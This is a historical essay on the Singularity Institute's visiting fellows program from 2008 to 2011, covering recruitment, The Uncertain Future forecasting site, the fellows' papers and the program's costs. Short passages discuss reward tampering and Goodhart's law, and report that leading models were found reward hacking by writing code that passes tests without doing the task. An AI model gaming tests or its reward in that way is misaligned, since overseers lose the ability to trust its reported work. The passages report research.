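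Yudkowsky was doing most of the institute's work on its central problem, and he had said that he could cooperate only with a narrow set of people. A mathematician who came to Santa Clara hoping to work with him on Friendly AI might not have met him at all. They could still have talked to Salamon, Vassar and the other fellows, which was enough for many people. But the limited access to Yudkowsky was odd for an institute that badly needed a second and third person working on the theory.

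All three enjoyed themselves and had few complaints. Kaj was writing publicly about people he still lived with, which gave him a reason to be tactful. Colthurst had already left and was mainly answering friends, so he had less reason to be polite, and his praise is more convincing. People who went home disappointed after a week probably did not write about it.

### Objections

Readers of the December call told Salamon why capable people had not applied before. Many blamed the document from around 2002 on joining Yudkowsky's future programming team. One reader remembered it going on for several pages about how even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. Another said it "smacked" of a club for the cool kids. A third reader was reminded of Reid Barton, who had won four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but suspected that Yudkowsky had meant to set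 a lower bar.

Yudkowsky answered that the document was for people who wanted to be on the final team that would program a Friendly AI, and did not apply to other work for the institute. A reader pointed out that it gave the impression that the institute had a use only for donors and programmers, with a few places for programmers who were not geniuses. Yudkowsky said he was certain it needed updating and that he had not looked at it in a long while.

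The readers were right about this, and their comments probably understate the damage, because anyone the document had put off for good would not have been there to complain. Everyone who did complain was still reading LessWrong years later and had come across an invitation to apply. The new call did work on some of them, including one reader who had thought they could not help the institute and applied that same day.

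The same document started an argument by saying that the team would probably program in Java, which several readers who had used the language could hardly believe. Yudkowsky explained that in 2002 he had wanted a language that was fast, well tested and, above all, not C++, and had expected Java to be the best choice when coding began "in a few years". In 2009 he added "HAH!" to that estimate. One reader suggested that a team of geniuses could design its own language while it waited for the theory. Another thought this would be disastrous, because the team would use up its energy building tools and cut itself off from other developers.

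Yudkowsky now thought the choice of programming language hardly mattered. He said anyone who could write an AI at all could write the code in C, "because AI is not a coding problem". He used the same reasoning to answer the commenter who wanted the institute to recruit at companies like Google and IBM instead of on an amateur site.

That answer is persuasive for research. A Google engineer would have had no AI to build in Santa Clara, and an engineering career doesn't guarantee a talent for decision theory. The answer is weaker for the rest of the institute's work. Salamon wanted managers, web designers and people who had run big projects, and companies employ many such people. She also wanted people who differed from the typical LessWrong reader, and a post on LessWrong was not an obvious way to find them. McCabe did pass the call on to SL4, but that was Yudkowsky's old mailing list, and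 many of its members would have known about the institute already. LessWrong was still a very good place to recruit for an institute with almost no money to spend on recruiting, because it had users who already cared about the subject and had left hundreds of comments for Salamon to judge them by.

The lack of structure is harder to judge. With free room and board, good company and no supervisor, fellows may have wasted a lot of time. None admitted to this, and Kaj's remark that he had trouble adapting is a much milder complaint. Jonsson told applicants that the choice of projects should work itself out as long as they had the interest and motivation. But he was a professional programmer with a gift for sticking at things, and what worked for him may not have worked for a student away from home for the first time. The points system is the best evidence that the freedom caused problems, since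 nobody would have bothered to introduce it if everyone had been choosing well.

The reader who could not easily take a month off without salary had pointed out a real problem for people with jobs, and the institute could do little about it without paying them. By May 2010 the institute was advertising stays as short as a week, which would fit into most vacations. A week is enough to meet everyone and join a few discussions, but probably not enough to write anything. Jonsson had stayed five weeks on his vacation in 2009, but Swedish law guarantees employees five weeks of vacation a year, while American law guarantees none. For most employees in the United States, a long stay meant unpaid leave or quitting.

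The people who could most easily come for two or three months were therefore students, recent graduates and people between jobs. Many were capable, and some were as well qualified as Blume. But Salamon had put management experience first on her December list, and people who have held positions of responsibility in large organizations can rarely take a summer off in exchange for room and board.

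## What the fellows wrote and built

The interns and visiting fellows produced one working website, several short papers and at least one unpublished draft. The papers went to conferences on computing and philosophy or straight onto the web. Fellows wrote some together and some with people from the institute, chiefly Salamon, a staff member, and her frequent coauthor Steve Rayhawk.

### The Uncertain Future

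The institute began funding The Uncertain Future in early 2008, according to *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011). In the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, the notes accompanying the code, the developers dated most of the work to that summer and credited seven people: Rayhawk, Salamon, McCabe, Michael Anissimov, Nelson, Bryan Bishop and Blume. So some of the 2008 interns probably worked on it. But the list can't be an exact record of that summer, because Blume did not arrive until 2009, and Jonsson, who worked on the site that year, is missing.

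*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented the site to the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Bellaterra, Spain, in early July 2009. The summer program had opened only in June, so most of the work must have been done before then. In a later edition of the paper, MIRI lists McCabe and Nelson as visiting fellows and the other three authors, Rayhawk, Salamon and Anissimov, under its own name. Of those three, only Salamon was among the four full-time employees Karnofsky counted in 2011. It is unclear whether the conference sent papers to referees.

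Rayhawk and colleagues objected that the best-known futurists each told a single story. People tend to find a vivid, detailed story convincing, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true. Experts make the same mistake, and some of them confidently predicted AI futures that others just as confidently rejected. Policymakers who listen to such stories neglect any possibility the stories leave out. Rayhawk and colleagues wanted people to state a range of possibilities for each part of the problem and use a computer to work out what the parts implied together.

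The home page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divided the question of when human-level AI would arrive into four parts: whether it is possible in principle, how long it would take if life went on as usual, how a nuclear war or other catastrophe would affect the research, and what would happen if scientists found ways to make people smarter. Visitors drew a probability curve for each input by pointing and clicking. Next to the curve, they could read what experts had said and sometimes click a button to load a curve representing an expert's claim, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast of fully intelligent robots before 2050.

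Some visitors to The Uncertain Future doubted that it made sense to put a probability on something that had never happened. In the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the developers answered with the example of a pedestrian who checks the road for cars but does not look up for falling anvils. The pedestrian has no statistics on anvils, but has evidently judged them less likely than cars. The developers used "probability" to mean the odds at which a person would be willing to act.

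### A worked example

The first stage of the calculation dealt with "neuromorphic" AI, a software copy of the brain detailed enough to be intelligent even if its programmers did not fully understand how it worked. *A5 Math* gave the probability of having such an AI by any given year as the product of three probabilities: that AI is possible at all, that there is enough hardware by then, and that enough is known about the brain by then.

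In an example with invented numbers, a visitor thinks there is a 90 percent chance that AI is possible in principle, and guesses that neuroscientists will know enough about the brain in 2040. The site represented uncertainty about dates with a log-normal curve starting in 1950, so the logarithm of the number of years after 1950 follows a bell curve. With a median of 90 years and a standard deviation of 0.25 in the natural logarithm, the chance of enough knowledge is about one in six by 2020 and seven in eight by 2070.

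Hardware needs several guesses:

- Running the brain model takes 10²¹ operations per second, and the visitor's standard deviation is 1.2 powers of ten, or a factor of 16.
- The best-funded project has $1 billion to spend, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, or a factor of 3.
- A dollar bought 10⁹ operations per second in 2010 and buys twice as much every two years until 2040, when progress stops. (On the actual site it leveled off gradually, and the date was uncertain.)

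Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the project needs 10¹² operations per second per dollar, which the market supplies in about 2030. The visitor combines the two uncertainties by adding their squares and taking the square root, which gives √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3 powers of ten. The chance of having enough hardware is therefore about 50 percent in 2030 and 88 percent by 2040.

| By | Enough hardware | Enough brain knowledge | Brain-like AI |
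|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13% | 16% | 2% |
| 2030 | 50% | 32% | 14% |
| 2040 | 88% | 50% | 40% |
| 2050 | 88% | 66% | 52% |
| 2060 | 88% | 79% | 62% |
| 2070 | 88% | 88% | 69% |

The last column is the product of the other two and the 90 percent, calculated before rounding. The 2030s are the most likely decade, so someone telling a story about this future would probably set it then, but that decade has only about 25 percent of the probability. There is a 31 percent chance that nothing arrives by 2070. Rayhawk and colleagues reported the same pattern among users, many of whom found that their main scenario had less than half of their total probability.

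Multiplying is correct only if the inputs are independent, and the developers admitted in their answers to users that these inputs are not. If a working copy of the brain has to include every neuron, it will need both more hardware and more neuroscience than if a coarse copy will do. In the illustration, if hardware and knowledge were perfectly correlated, the chance of AI by 2020 would be 11 percent instead of 2, and by 2070 it would be 79 percent instead of 69. Assuming independence made the calculation simple enough for a web page, but it removed most of the probability of early arrival, which would have given an institute worried about AI the least time to prepare.

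Visitors next estimated when programmers might build AI without copying the brain. The developers explained in *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* that they treated this as a second, independent route. If the routes have a 69 percent and a 50 percent chance of success by 2070, the chance that both fail is 0.31 × 0.5, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 85 percent.

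The next topics were possible catastrophes and a technique for producing smarter researchers by selecting embryos over several generations in the laboratory, without any of them growing to adulthood. The developers assumed that smarter people would speed up AI research but would not affect the risk of catastrophe or the creation of even smarter people, and they called this assumption a potential inaccuracy.

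### Whether the forecasts were any good

One LessWrong user posted results giving a 70 percent chance of brain-like AI by 2070, about 90 percent for AI of any kind, and a 48 percent chance that an accident would make the question moot first. The user did not "deeply endorse" the numbers. They had wanted to answer that selecting embryos might make research worse, but the graph did not extend far enough, and they wished for a question about energy supplies. They also felt that the end date of 2070 was influencing their guesses. The developers warned users that people stick too closely to numbers they have just seen, but the screen had to show some numbers.

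Visitors would have gained little by accepting an expert's date for AI. *How We're Predicting AI* examined 95 predictions that could count as dates for AI's arrival, drawn from a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the institute had collected. It found that the experts contradicted each other and did no better than non-experts. This criticism applies less strongly to narrower inputs, such as the future price of computing, where there was a long record to extrapolate from.

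The site was most useful to people who disagreed. Two users whose estimates of when AI would arrive differed by 30 years could compare their inputs and find that they disagreed only about neuroscience. Rayhawk and colleagues hoped people would use the site this way, but they reported no experiment on whether using it improved people's forecasts, and their paper contains no forecast of their own.

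The developers also expected programmers to choose between copying the brain and working from a theory of intelligence. Today's large language models fit neither description well, since their makers neither simulated a brain nor had such a theory. The calculation could still include them if a user counted them under the second heading, but the experts and examples provided would not have led a user to think of them.

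The institute released the site's code in early 2011 under the GPL, a license that lets anyone use and change it. The program ran as a Java applet in the browser, and in 2013 a LessWrong commenter pointed out that browsers had practically abandoned Java. Another commenter complained that the boxes kept changing back to their old values, and gave up because after about the sixth question the site stopped explaining what the numbers meant.

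### Small differences between moral theories

*Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) is about machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave morally. Some researchers had proposed building artificial moral agents around consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Jonsson was at the 2009 summer program. Shulman was not yet on the staff, and MIRI lists him as a visiting fellow on another paper. Tarleton worked on papers with the other two and was at the house when komponisto visited in 2010, but his formal status in 2009 is unconfirmed.

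"Which Consequentialism? Machine Ethics and Moral Divergence" objects that "consequentialism" covers many theories. A consequentialist has to decide what makes an outcome good, whose good counts and how to add it up. The paper calls these open choices "free variables" and partly classifies the answers philosophers have given. People's intuitions about the best settings conflict, so a programmer cannot just look up the right ones.

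An invented example shows how much one setting can matter. Suppose a machine can bring about either a world of 10 billion people who each have a welfare of 8 or one of 100 billion people who each have a welfare of 1. If it maximizes total welfare, it will choose the second world, by 100 billion to 80 billion. If it maximizes average welfare, it will choose the first, by 8 to 1. Both calculations use the same definition and measurements of welfare, and differ only in whether they divide the total by the number of people. The choice can also depend on a measurement. If the people in the larger world had a welfare of 0.7 instead of 1, a machine that maximizes total welfare would choose the smaller world.

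Human utilitarians of both kinds mostly lead similar lives. Neither kind can choose the world's population, and both have the same ordinary affections and are reluctant to do things that horrify their neighbors. Shulman and his coauthors compared machines with human believers in the same principles, and thought that human-level machines raised special problems. The comparison is good because a theory that seems harmless in a person may be harmless only because of the person's other motives and limited power. A machine with only the theory and far more options lacks those restraints.

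Their companion paper, *Machine ethics and superintelligence* (2009), explains when the worry applies. Machine ethicists usually assumed that people would develop machines step by step, within a human society, and that the machines' abilities would not differ much from those already known. The three authors agreed that this described the near future well, but wanted advance work on machines that matched or exceeded people, for which these assumptions might fail.

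A programmer might reply that the machine should treat the correct theory as uncertain and give some weight to each. This would prevent the most extreme choices, but somebody would still have to set the weights, which adds another free variable. The programmer could instead leave out moral theories and teach the machine from examples of human judgment. That is closer to the paper's conclusion that machine ethics would have to draw on moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgments. It is also closer to how companies train language models, largely from examples and feedback.

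But moral psychology cannot settle the matter by itself. If people's intuitions conflict, as the authors said, an accurate account of them will contain the same conflicts. The argument is therefore stronger as a warning than as a plan. It shows that no one could carry out the instruction "program it to do the most good", which was useful to point out because some people were proposing something similar.

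Both papers appeared in the proceedings of the Asia-Pacific Computing and Philosophy Conference, which met at the University of Tokyo in October 2009. *Which consequentialism?* is three pages long, about the length of an extended abstract, and it is unclear whether anyone refereed it. Its argument led to an entry on LessWrong's wiki, *Moral divergence*, which summarizes the paper and uses the term for the amount of disagreement among scholars over the details of consequentialist theories.

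A vacationing software developer had helped write two conference papers within about four months of the program's opening, which was quick for a summer program. Shulman's experience probably helped a lot, which supports Salamon's original idea of looking for people with a record of finishing papers.

### Minds that people can copy

Kaas, Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and Peter Salamon wrote a paper on the economics of software minds for the 2010 European Conference on Computing and Philosophy. Anna Salamon was on the institute's staff, and Rayhawk was affiliated with it. Kaas had worked with Blume and Hay in the summer of 2009 on what was probably an early version of the paper, since Blume remembered learning economics for it. Kaas was therefore likely a participant, though this is unconfirmed.

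The institute called the project "Software Minds and Endogenous Growth". A software mind is a program that can do the work of a person. Training each human worker takes about twenty years, but once a software worker exists, anyone with a spare computer can copy it in minutes.

The effect on wages follows from textbook economics. Suppose a third of all income goes to capital, such as machines and buildings, the rest goes to labor, and the software workers are as good as the human ones. If the number of workers rises a thousandfold while capital and technology stay the same, output rises a hundredfold, and so does the income of capital owners. But wages fall by 90 percent, because each worker has only a thousandth as much equipment. To restore wages, either capital must also grow a thousandfold or technology must become ten times as productive.

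The disagreement is over which of these grows fastest. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that software workers could multiply as quickly as manufacturers can make chips, while factories and roads take much longer to build. If that is right, wages could fall below what people need to live on. The assumption about speed could be wrong in either direction, and the calculation also treats human and software workers as interchangeable. People would keep better wages in any job where customers insisted on a human.

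In models of endogenous growth, the economy produces its own technological progress instead of receiving it at a fixed rate from outside. Earlier work on machine intelligence sometimes left this out deliberately to keep the estimates conservative. It matters because software minds can do research. Alignment Forum's *Economic consequences of AGI* describes the resulting loop, in which better machine intelligence leads to more and better research on machine intelligence.

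How strong the loop is depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Take the simplest case, in which each researcher adds the same amount to technology every year:

- With a fixed number of human researchers, technology improves by the same amount each year, so its growth rate slowly falls.
- If the researchers are software, and better technology lets the economy run proportionally more of them, technology grows exponentially.
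- If past discoveries also make new ones easier, growth keeps accelerating, and in the equations technology becomes infinite at a finite date.
- If people have already found the easy ideas and the rest are harder, the growth rate falls even with software researchers.

No economy becomes infinite, so the third case only means that growth would run into some limit the model leaves out. Computing hardware is an obvious one. Copying a mind takes almost no resources, but each copy needs hardware to run on. If researchers need computers to run on, and factories can add computers only at a certain rate, technology may grow steadily without ever exploding. This is the main objection to drawing quick conclusions from such models, and whether it succeeds depends on facts about chips and research that nobody had in 2010.

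The institute invited donors to pay for particular projects through a challenge grant, but only two papers attracted earmarked money, and this paper was not one of them. Most donors weren't interested in choosing and gave to general funds. The authors kept developing the paper after the conference, but some time later it had still not become a journal article. Later work on digital minds cites it together with Hanson's.

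In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010), listed as a visiting fellow in MIRI's edition, asked how copied minds would treat each other. He meant emulations, programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to replace people in almost every job. A single emulation could have thousands of copies, which would diverge as they had different experiences but still have much in common.

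Shulman argued that competition would favor groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a "superorganism" would resemble an ant colony, whose workers die for relatives. A group would spend less on copies that accept deletion when they are no longer useful than on copies that hire lawyers to resist it. It could also trust its members more than a company can trust its employees. Shulman thought this loyalty might make superorganisms dangerous, because they could override human values, but it might also help solve problems of global coordination.

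The argument depends on copies caring more about the group than about their own survival, but a copy of someone who fears death would fear it too. Shulman answered that selection could overcome this, since if even a few people were willing to be copied on these terms, their copies could outcompete everyone else's. This seems plausible where the law permits such copying, and the paper matters in practice because a government might have to decide whether to permit it before the first group grew large.

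### Goals after a change of worldview

Peter de Blanc's paper is the most mathematical of the group. He gave the Singularity Institute as his affiliation, but this does not prove that he was ever a visiting fellow. The paper came at least partly from the same circle, since he thanked Roko Mijic, with whom he had discussed the ideas in 2009, and Rayhawk, who had criticized earlier drafts extensively.

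An agent in decision theory has a utility function, which scores each possible state of the world by how good it is. The agent describes those states using an "ontology", a list of the things that exist and the conditions they can be in. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asked what happens to the utility function when the agent learns that its ontology is wrong.

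His example is a machine that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. Then the machine learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its description of the world. Its goal is now undefined, even though it understands the room better than before.

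Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the machine's own inputs, which stay the same even when its model of the world changes. AIXI, the ideal agent that had impressed Colthurst, works this way and maximizes the numbers on its reward channel. De Blanc was not satisfied with this, because people who build a machine want it to change the world outside, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. A machine built to maximize the signal may tamper with it.

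He proposed translating the goal. The agent looks for a map from each state in the new ontology to states in the old one, and judges a new state by the old states that correspond to it. The map can be uncertain. If a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, its utility is 0.6 times the first old state's utility plus 0.4 times the second's.

To find the map, he compared the predictions of the two ontologies. Suppose the agent has to predict what will happen if it moves left. It can use the new model directly, or it can translate its present state into the old model, predict the result there and translate that back. With a good pair of maps, the two answers will be nearly the same. De Blanc's program searched for the pair that minimized the mismatch for every action, in both directions, and also for what the agent's sensors would report.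 He measured the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. In the agent's model, the corridor has four positions, and its goal is to be at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five positions. The program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It sometimes got stuck on inferior answers, so he ran it ten times and took the best result.

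In that result, the ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and the new second and fourth positions correspond to the old second and third. The new middle position is split almost evenly between those two old positions. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

This was an easy test because the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end, so the sensors alone nearly determine what the goal should become. A harder test would be a goal that the agent cannot see directly, like the temperature example that opened the paper, but the method cannot handle that. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical when there are many. De Blanc acknowledged these limits, called the method ad hoc, and hoped the paper would be a starting point for work on the subject.

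Colthurst criticized the paper in 2013. He thought the agent would seldom need to search for a map, because the evidence that overturns the old ontology usually supplies one. Special relativity, for example, ruled out velocities above the speed of light, but it also provided rules for combining velocities and for turning accelerations into new velocities. His larger objection concerned cases where the new ontology is more detailed than the old one. An agent might believe that a line has ten positions, want to be as far along it as possible, and then find that there are a hundred. If it sorts the new positions into ten groups of ten, it will be indifferent between positions in the same group, although it presumably ought to prefer the farther ones.

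A reader replied that de Blanc's maps are probabilistic and so need not produce such steps. The corridor example supports this. If the four old positions had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, his map would give the five new ones utilities of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, and the middle value is sensible. But it is sensible because the middle position lies halfway between two old ones, and a similar result isn't guaranteed for the longer line.

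Colthurst suggested giving the agent preferences about utility functions, for instance that they be smooth, symmetrical or simple, and letting it pick the best one that agrees on average with the old goal. He recognized that this moves the difficulty to the second-level preferences, which the designers now have to get right.

A later LessWrong commenter questioned whether the crisis would happen. The commenter argued that if programmers give an AI a fixed set of hypotheses and define its goal over the same set, it can never leave them. It will either become more and more confused or find a way to describe the new physics in the old terms, and in both cases the goal still applies. This is a fair point about that kind of AI, but the commenter also thought it unlikely that people would build one. A system that learns its own concepts may well learn some that its designers never attached a goal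 to.

De Blanc put the short paper on a preprint server in May 2011, without peer review. A LessWrong reader started a discussion of it, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, and its name for the problem entered the site's wiki. In LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, the writers extended the term to people, with the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to work out what to want instead. Blume had been through something like this before he moved to Santa Clara. The paper stayed in use longer than most of the fellows' other work, and by 2016 a student at the University of Tartu in Estonia had written a thesis on the problem.

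### Colthurst's draft and other work

Colthurst's rough draft on Goodhart's law, which he never published, was part philosophy and part computer science. He illustrated the law with the Federal Reserve, whose economists might observe that unemployment is low when inflation is high. If they then raise inflation to reduce unemployment, the pattern can disappear. Colthurst argued that AIs face a version of the same problem, and that it gets worse as they become more powerful.

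Power should matter because a machine that searches harder can be more wrong about how good its chosen option is. Suppose a machine scores its options, and half of the variation in the scores comes from real value and half from random error, both following bell curves. If it picks the best of 10 options, the winner's score will overstate its real value by about 1.1 standard deviations of the error on average. If it picks the best of 1,000, the overstatement is about 2.3. The winner is still a good option in this example. But when large errors are common, or when the machine can influence its own score, a harder search may produce an option that scores well but is worthless.

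By 2025 and 2026 researchers were studying this experimentally as "reward hacking". They had found leading models doing it, for example by writing code that passed the tests without doing the task.

Nelson and Blume's Honest AI had a demo online by May 2010. Blume told Kaj that the world needed it despite Amazon's reviews because Amazon quoted newspaper critics only when they were favorable and left the rest to customers. A respected science writer's article explaining that a book's thesis was wrong, for example, would not appear beside the book. Honest AI was a start-up project rather than the institute's, though its aim of making good arguments easier to find would have fit most of Salamon's calls.

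The fellows' other work is less well documented. They helped with the Summit and its website, wrote LessWrong posts and wiki entries, and proofread each other's papers. In addition to Colthurst's application to the National Science Foundation, the institute wrote a funding proposal for improving The Uncertain Future. In March 2010, Salamon updated her *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* with a link to the institute's list of grant proposals, so that applicants could see what they might work on.

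## Berkeley, early 2011, and the question of value for money

### Leaving Santa Clara

By the autumn of 2010 Murray was running the fellowship, and he asked LessWrong readers with skills that were unusual in the group to come and teach the fellows. In *Bye Bye Benton* (2010), posted on 9 November, he announced that the program would leave 3755 Benton Street at the end of the month for a "larger and more permanent location in Berkeley", though nothing was final yet. Readers could meet the staff and fellows at one last party in the house on Saturday the 13th.

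Murray did not explain the move, but the comments suggest one reason. One person wanted a ride to the party from San Francisco and another wanted one from Berkeley, both about 40 miles away. A third congratulated the program on getting out of Santa Clara.

The fellows were still in temporary quarters around New Year, according to a reply in *Where in the world is the SIAI house*, and the institute may never have found a permanent location. In February it was considering upgrading its living and working space. It rented apartments in downtown Berkeley for the later fellows, and Muehlhauser afterwards said these had cost more than proper bookkeeping or a new website would have. The fellowship ended at the end of March, four months after leaving Santa Clara, and Murray planned to start its successor, Rationality Boot Camp, in June.

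### The GiveWell interview

Most of what is known about those four months comes from Karnofsky's notes on his February 2011 interview for GiveWell. He had asked Vassar whom to meet, and Vassar put him in touch with Murray. Justin Shovelain and a donor sat in on the interview. Murray, Willey and Vassar then sent corrections.

Muehlhauser later called Murray's answers in the interview problematic and said they did not represent the institute's positions well. Louie Helm, the former Santa Clara resident who became director of development that September, complained that Karnofsky had picked an employee who knew nothing, and guessed that nobody in charge had seen the notes before they appeared. Helm was wrong about the notes, since Willey was chief operating officer and had supplied a figure for the institute's receipts. His complaint about Murray has some merit where Murray was speaking about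 the institute's overall plans, but Murray ran the fellowship and was the right person to ask about it.

### What the fellows were working on

According to the main text of the notes, the fellows' subjects included modeling friendliness and the Fermi paradox. Murray added in a comment that the fellows were also formalizing and revising updateless decision theory, a proposal that an agent should choose a whole policy instead of one act at a time, and researching intelligence augmentation, which means making people smarter.

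Murray did not elaborate on "modeling friendliness", but it presumably meant trying to describe mathematically what a Friendly AI would aim at, or a simplified version of that aim.

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of another civilization, even though the galaxy is billions of years old and contains a vast number of planets. The fellows wanted to know what this implied about humanity's chances of colonizing the stars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion planets could have produced a civilization visible from Earth, and that none did. A lifeless planet's chance of producing one is then probably not much more than one in a billion. If one planet in a million gets as far as humanity has, the chance of going on to become visible is about one in a thousand or less, which would be terrible news. If only one in a billion gets this far, the difficult part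 may already be over, and the empty sky is little evidence about the future.

This is obviously connected with existential risk, but less closely with AI. A machine that destroyed its makers might well go on to colonize the galaxy, and astronomers might then notice the machine. The silence is therefore better evidence about risks that leave nothing behind, such as nuclear war or a plague, than about the risk the institute worked on.

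Intelligence augmentation bears more directly on AI, since smarter people might solve the problem of Friendliness. But they might also build AI sooner, and The Uncertain Future included embryo selection in its forecast on that assumption. Augmentation therefore helps only if it speeds up safety work more than it speeds up everything else, and a few volunteers had little chance of determining in one winter whether it would.

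Two residents, de Blanc and Rayhawk, had more definite tasks. Both had been surveying the literature on AGI and were now preparing demonstrations for an AGI conference that Google was hosting that August. De Blanc had already submitted a paper. Karnofsky listed him as a research fellow, but the institute had called him a visiting fellow in its list of papers from 2009, so his title had evidently changed.

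It is hard to say how well the rest of the group worked. A commenter who knew the fellowship wrote under *Rationality Boot Camp*, Murray's announcement of the next program, that most visiting fellows had been students or unemployed and did most of their work and recreation close to one another. A friend of the commenter's had found them not very practical or "results-oriented". The commenter remembered some practical people from the summer groups, but the friend had met only fellows from other times of year. The commenter wondered whether the groups differed because students came in summer and unemployed people came the rest of the year. This is one person's second-hand impression, though it fits the terms of the program.

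### What it cost

The fellowship cost about $15,000 a month, and the institute spent around $500,000 a year. At that rate, a full year of the program would have cost $180,000, or 36 percent of the total. The four full-time employees earned $226,000 between them: $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Vassar, about $50,000 for Willey and $36,000 for Salamon. That leaves roughly $94,000 for everything else. The institute said the Singularity Summit brought in slightly more than it cost.

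| Item | Yearly rate | Share of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Four full-time salaries | $226,000 | 45% |
| Fellowship | $180,000 | 36% |
| Everything else | $94,000 | 19% |

The program ran in Berkeley for less than a year. If it cost $15,000 a month for the four months from December to March, the total was $60,000, or 12 percent of a year's spending.

Karnofsky's notes contradict themselves on who received a stipend. According to one sentence, all the fellows, as well as Murray, received room and board plus $1,500 a month. Two sentences later, only de Blanc, Rayhawk and Murray receive the $1,500, and the others get just room and board. The second version is more likely to be right, because it names the recipients and because Salamon had never offered visiting fellows a stipend. Karnofsky also explained that he had put some of the institute's corrections straight into the text, so the second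 version may be a correction he added without removing the mistake.

The program's value for money depends on how many people received the stipend. Suppose that housing, feeding and flying in one person still cost about $1,000 a month, as it had in Santa Clara. If everybody also received $1,500, then $15,000 paid for six people. If only three did, their stipends came to $4,500, and the remaining $10,500 covered those expenses for about ten people, including the three. In that case, nearly a third of the cost was pay for Murray and two people doing research for the institute, and each volunteer cost only about $1,000 a month.

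### Whether it paid for itself

The institute told Karnofsky that the fellowship had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". It did not name any donors or amounts, or say which months it was counting.

The claim is more ambitious than it sounds. Ten fellows at the Santa Clara rate cost $120,000 a year. Over the previous year the institute had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000, of which $250,000 came from Thiel, who had been a donor since before there were any fellows. That left $250,000 to $450,000 from other sources, probably including some income from the Summit. To cover its costs, the program would have had to bring in 27 to 48 percent of that. One or two wealthy donors who got to know the institute through the house could have given that much. Former fellows donating part of their salaries are unlikely to have done so by early 2011, since it would have taken 12 of them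 giving $10,000 each.

A proper count would also have to exclude money that would have come in anyway. Blume was a graduate student in physics before Salamon recruited him, so his later donations probably owe something to the program. Jonsson already had a profession and an interest in the institute, and might have sent money from Sweden even if he had never visited the house. The count would also have to weigh the donations against the months Salamon and Murray spent answering applicants and looking after the people who came.

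Some fellows did become donors. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists both Blume and Helm among the backers of a fundraiser in which large donors matched everybody else's gifts. But that was months after the interview, and the list does not give individual amounts. Another backer was "Clippy", presumably the paperclip-loving commenter who had asked about applying in 2010, so people could evidently become major donors without having lived with the institute.

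Murray had a reason to present his own program favorably, and the institute could not easily have checked his claim. Muehlhauser later said that before September 2011 the institute had no donor database, or a very broken one, and hardly tracked what its major projects cost. Somebody probably remembered a few generous people who had passed through the house, added up roughly what they gave, and compared that with the rent.

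Even an accurate figure would not have settled whether the program was worth running. The institute wanted money to work on AI risk, and a program that only attracts enough donations to sustain itself has not yet done any of that work. Good research or a good recruit would have justified $180,000 a year without any donations. By that standard the program had fallen short of the institute's expectations, and Shulman wrote that the institute had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to make progress on its planned papers through the fellowship.

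### Reading the tax forms

Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader, soon tried to work out from public records where the money went. His *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) goes through the tax forms the institute filed for 2002 to 2009. He had no connection with the institute and had never given it money, but the fellowship and the coming boot camp had made him think he might want to. He had already pledged enough to send one person to a short version of the camp.

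Reinhart could not tell from the forms what the fellowship cost. The institute had put part of it under "program expenses", together with the Summit, and part under "other". The forms also spread the $101,577 reported for the 2007 Summit over several sections. Reinhart suggested that the institute itemize its programs in more detail, which the law did not require but donors would find useful. The forms covered little of the fellowship, which began in June 2009, because the filing for 2010 was not out yet.

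He was nevertheless impressed. The institute seemed to have done more in 2009 than in 2008 while spending less, and its officers' pay had fallen as its programs grew. He worried that it depended on a few large donors and had less than a year's expenses in the bank, but he decided to give more than he had pledged. His review is good evidence that the institute lived within its means. However, spending less while starting a new program is only an achievement if the program is good, and tax forms don't show whether it was.

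Reinhart also pointed out that the cost of more research fellows "has to be weighed against" programs like the visiting fellowship. Based on the figures from February, $180,000 would have paid for five more researchers at Salamon's salary, or two at Yudkowsky's with money left over. But suitable researchers were hard to find. The institute told Karnofsky that it liked to keep a small surplus in case it met great people it wanted to hire, and the fellowship was one of its few ways of meeting them.

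He also recommended moving to a cheaper part of the world. This was sensible advice for a program whose main expense was room and board, and it came just after the institute had moved from one costly city to another. Commenters replied that the institute needed to be near the Bay Area's industry and universities, and that splitting the group between two places would make it harder to work together.

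Another commenter, alarmed by the 2009 theft, asked how the institute would protect dangerous research from untrustworthy people with access to it if it could not protect its bank account. An open house full of visitors looks like an obvious weak point. Someone replied that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's AI work was a separate "box" from the fellowship and the Summit.

### Karnofsky's doubts

Karnofsky agreed with more of the institute's case than most outsiders did. He thought an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a Friendly one, if somebody could build it first, would be enormously beneficial. But he did not expect the institute's work to help. People he thought should know better mostly ignored or disagreed with its arguments, and few of the impressive people who spoke at the Summit endorsed the institute's ability to carry out its mission.

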